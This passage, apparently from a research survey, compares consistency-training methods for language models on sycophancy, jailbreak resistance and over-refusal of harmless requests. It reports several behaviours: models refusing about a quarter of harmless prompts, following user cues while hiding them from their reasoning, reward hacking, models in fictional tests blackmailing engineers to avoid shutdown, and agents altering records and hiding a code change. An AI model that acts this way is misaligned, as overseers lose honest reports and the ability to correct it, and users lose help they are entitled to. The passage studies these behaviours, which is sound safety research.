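| Gemma 3 27B: harmless refused, XSTest | 7.0 | 16.7 | 14.0 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B: harmless refused, WildJailbreak | 2.9 | 30.1 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 10.6 |

BCT almost eliminated successful attacks on Gemini in the ClearHarm test, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. The safety examples contained only refusals. The researchers deliberately left out the usual examples of harmless requests that a model should answer, though they expect that adding them would help. The harmless sets have only 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. ACT corrected much less but caused fewer refusals of harmless requests on WildJailbreak.

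Training a model on its own answers wasn't always best for safety. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT lowered attack success on ClearHarm from 88.8 to 33.7 percent, while training on answers from the previous model generation lowered it to 3.9 percent. The model's own answers had a clearer advantage in general knowledge, where BCT scored higher than training on older answers in all three models compared.

### Four versions on five models

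Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well, but a later comparison, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), found that ACT reduced it far more. The paper also tested two new versions. MLPCT matches activations inside the layers' feed-forward blocks, and AttCT matches the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The table shows how many percentage points a user's suggestion added to the rate of wrong answers on the paper's held-out test. The last row instead gives the average score on the Perez benchmark, where 50 is neutral.

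| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.6 | 41.8 | 2.1 | 10.4 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.7 | 17.7 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 12.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.2 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.9 | 33.1 | 1.1 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| Perez benchmark, average | 90 | 79 | 80 | 84 | 84 |

The three internal methods nearly eliminated the effect of a suggested answer, but the models still sided with users on most questions of opinion. BCT's lower Perez average comes almost entirely from Gemma 3 27B, which fell from 92 to 46. The other four models averaged 90 before BCT and 88 after. Removing a model's sensitivity to one kind of cue can therefore leave most of its sycophancy in place.

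BCT also did little against jailbreaks in Gautam and colleagues' study. Attack success on ClearHarm averaged 35 percent before training and 36 percent after, whereas Irpan and colleagues had seen large drops. The two groups used different training prompts and settings. Gautam and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, and Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so BCT may have been undertrained in the later study. AttCT lowered average attack success to 27 percent but raised it in Qwen3 4B from 6 to 27 percent.

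Other tests show that BCT can correct a model that behaves well without the cue. Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned three models on harmful advice about extreme sports, under an instruction that described the harmful behaviour. The models later gave misaligned answers 29 to 40 percent of the time when the prompt included that instruction, and almost never when it didn't. The researchers then collected 200 answers that each model gave without the instruction, and trained it to give those answers to the same prompts with the instruction added. Misalignment fell to nearly zero, while training on the same number of ordinary instruction examples removed only part of it.

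A correction can also generalise to situations where it does harm. When researchers used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B calm after users repeatedly rejected its answers, the attack success rate on ClearHarm rose from 49 to 87 percent. They suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which helps with a frustrated user but not with a harmful request.

### Following a suggestion without mentioning it

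BCT can make a model less open about why it gives an answer. It trains the model to copy, word for word, a reply to a prompt that contained no suggestion from the user. That reply never mentions a suggestion, so copying it trains the model not to mention suggestions, even when it still follows them.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, measured this effect in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B by counting how often replies mentioned a cue that had switched the model to the suggested answer. BCT substantially reduced these mentions, including for kinds of cue not used in training. A control trained only on plain questions did not show the same drop. Leaving out the cue hides the reason for an answer from anyone who reads the model's reasoning, although it is not a lie under the MASK benchmark's definition. *Position* (2026)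 treats agreement between a model's behaviour and its account of that behaviour as another form of consistency. BCT can weaken this form while improving consistency between prompts.

Imran and colleagues' alternative, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning to match only how often the model chooses the suggested answer. Let p be that rate with the cue and q the rate without it. Each reply to the prompt with the cue gets the reward

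−(p − q)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the reply chooses the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. If p is 40 percent and q is 5 percent, following the suggestion earns −0.21 and resisting it earns +0.14. The wording of the reply has no direct effect on the reward, so the model remains free to mention the cue.

On cues not used in training, rate matching reduced sycophancy as much as BCT in Llama. It reduced sycophancy more than BCT in GPT OSS, where BCT did not lower the average. Rate matching did not significantly reduce how often the models mentioned any of those cues, although GPT OSS mentioned the training cue less often. The method needed only 64 questions, but the researchers sampled 256 replies to each, or 16,384 in all.

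### When the plain answer is already bad

Every version of consistency training trains the model to behave more as it does without the cue, which limits how much the training can correct. If a model refuses a harmful request 60 percent of the time when asked plainly and 5 percent of the time under a manipulative framing, perfect consistency would raise the second figure to 60 percent. If it never refuses the plain request, it has no refusals to copy. A model that lies when asked plainly would learn to lie under the framing too.

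Irpan and colleagues state that the method teaches no new good behaviour and could make a model "consistently unsafe", so they kept only harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly. This filter selects examples by agreement, but it measures agreement without the manipulative framing and therefore keeps examples that correct the model's response to that framing. It also requires an outside judgement that refusing was right.

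Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested models trained to misbehave. To make a model sycophantic, they fine-tuned it on about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was right and the model confirmed it. These models endorsed wrong answers 78 percent of the time on average. The table shows the average change in the rates of three kinds of misbehaviour after consistency training, in percentage points, with each average taken over 20 runs. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and emergent misalignment means general misbehaviour after training on narrow harmful examples.

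| Behaviour | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Only two of the 20 ACT runs reduced sycophancy. Seven BCT runs did, but that could be due to chance. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to their own starting models, which were already so sycophantic that their answers to plain prompts often showed the same behaviour.

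This explanation fits the limit described above, but the paper's own example fits the explanation less well, because the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no user's answer to agree with. Training may instead have damaged the models' general abilities. Models trained with ACT and BCT averaged 28 and 26 percent on MMLU, where guessing would give 25. A model that can't do the arithmetic can't correct the user either, and it may be too weak to exploit a scoring flaw. The experiment is a serious warning about applying the method to a badly behaved model, but it does not establish that consistency caused the rise in sycophancy.

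### Targets from written principles and self-critique

When the plain answer is poor, a developer can try to get a better one from the same model by adding helpful text to the prompt. Constitutional AI does this with written principles. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the method in two stages. In the first, a model answers prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, criticises each answer against a principle and revises it. The revisions become targets for supervised fine-tuning. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers using a randomly chosen principle, and its judgements serve as preference labels for reinforcement learning.

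Like consistency training, Constitutional AI trains the model towards answers it gives in one context but rarely in another. It gets these answers by adding a helpful influence to the prompt rather than removing a harmful one, so it can correct behaviour that is bad even without a harmful influence. It still depends on the model recognising the fault. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the method succeeds only when the revision is better than the draft, and warns that a model may learn to repeat safety language without understanding it.

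Asking a model to improve its answers without saying what counts as better may make it more sycophantic. Africa and Mani had models review their own drafts and write an "improved, final version", without giving them any principles to follow, and then trained them on the results. Sycophancy rose by an average of 7.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.7 points when the models were trained on their first answers, though the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The same self-critique reduced reward hacking by 11.6 points.

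*Reflect* (2026) offers a possible reason. When its researchers ran a self-critique method without their written principles, the model sometimes based its feedback on values it probably already held, such as helpfulness. A sycophantic model might consider agreeable replies more helpful and revise its own to be more agreeable. A written principle such as "correct the user's factual mistakes, whoever they are" would give the critique a different standard, but neither study tested whether it would reverse the rise in sycophancy.

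Using written principles also has drawbacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that Constitutional AI makes models less harmful but also less helpful, and that training on its synthetic data can cause small models such as Llama 3 8B to collapse.

There is less evidence about honesty than about refusals. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests, but blackmail doesn't require lying, so this progress is only weak evidence about honesty. In later simulated deployments, Anthropic still found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

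The MASK benchmark would suit a more direct test, because it pairs a neutral question with a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie. A developer could take the answers the model gives consistently to the neutral questions and train it to give the same answers under pressure. The developer could then measure how often the model lies when the facts and kinds of pressure were not used in training. The consistency-training experiments described here measured sycophancy, jailbreaks and other misbehaviour, but did not include this test.
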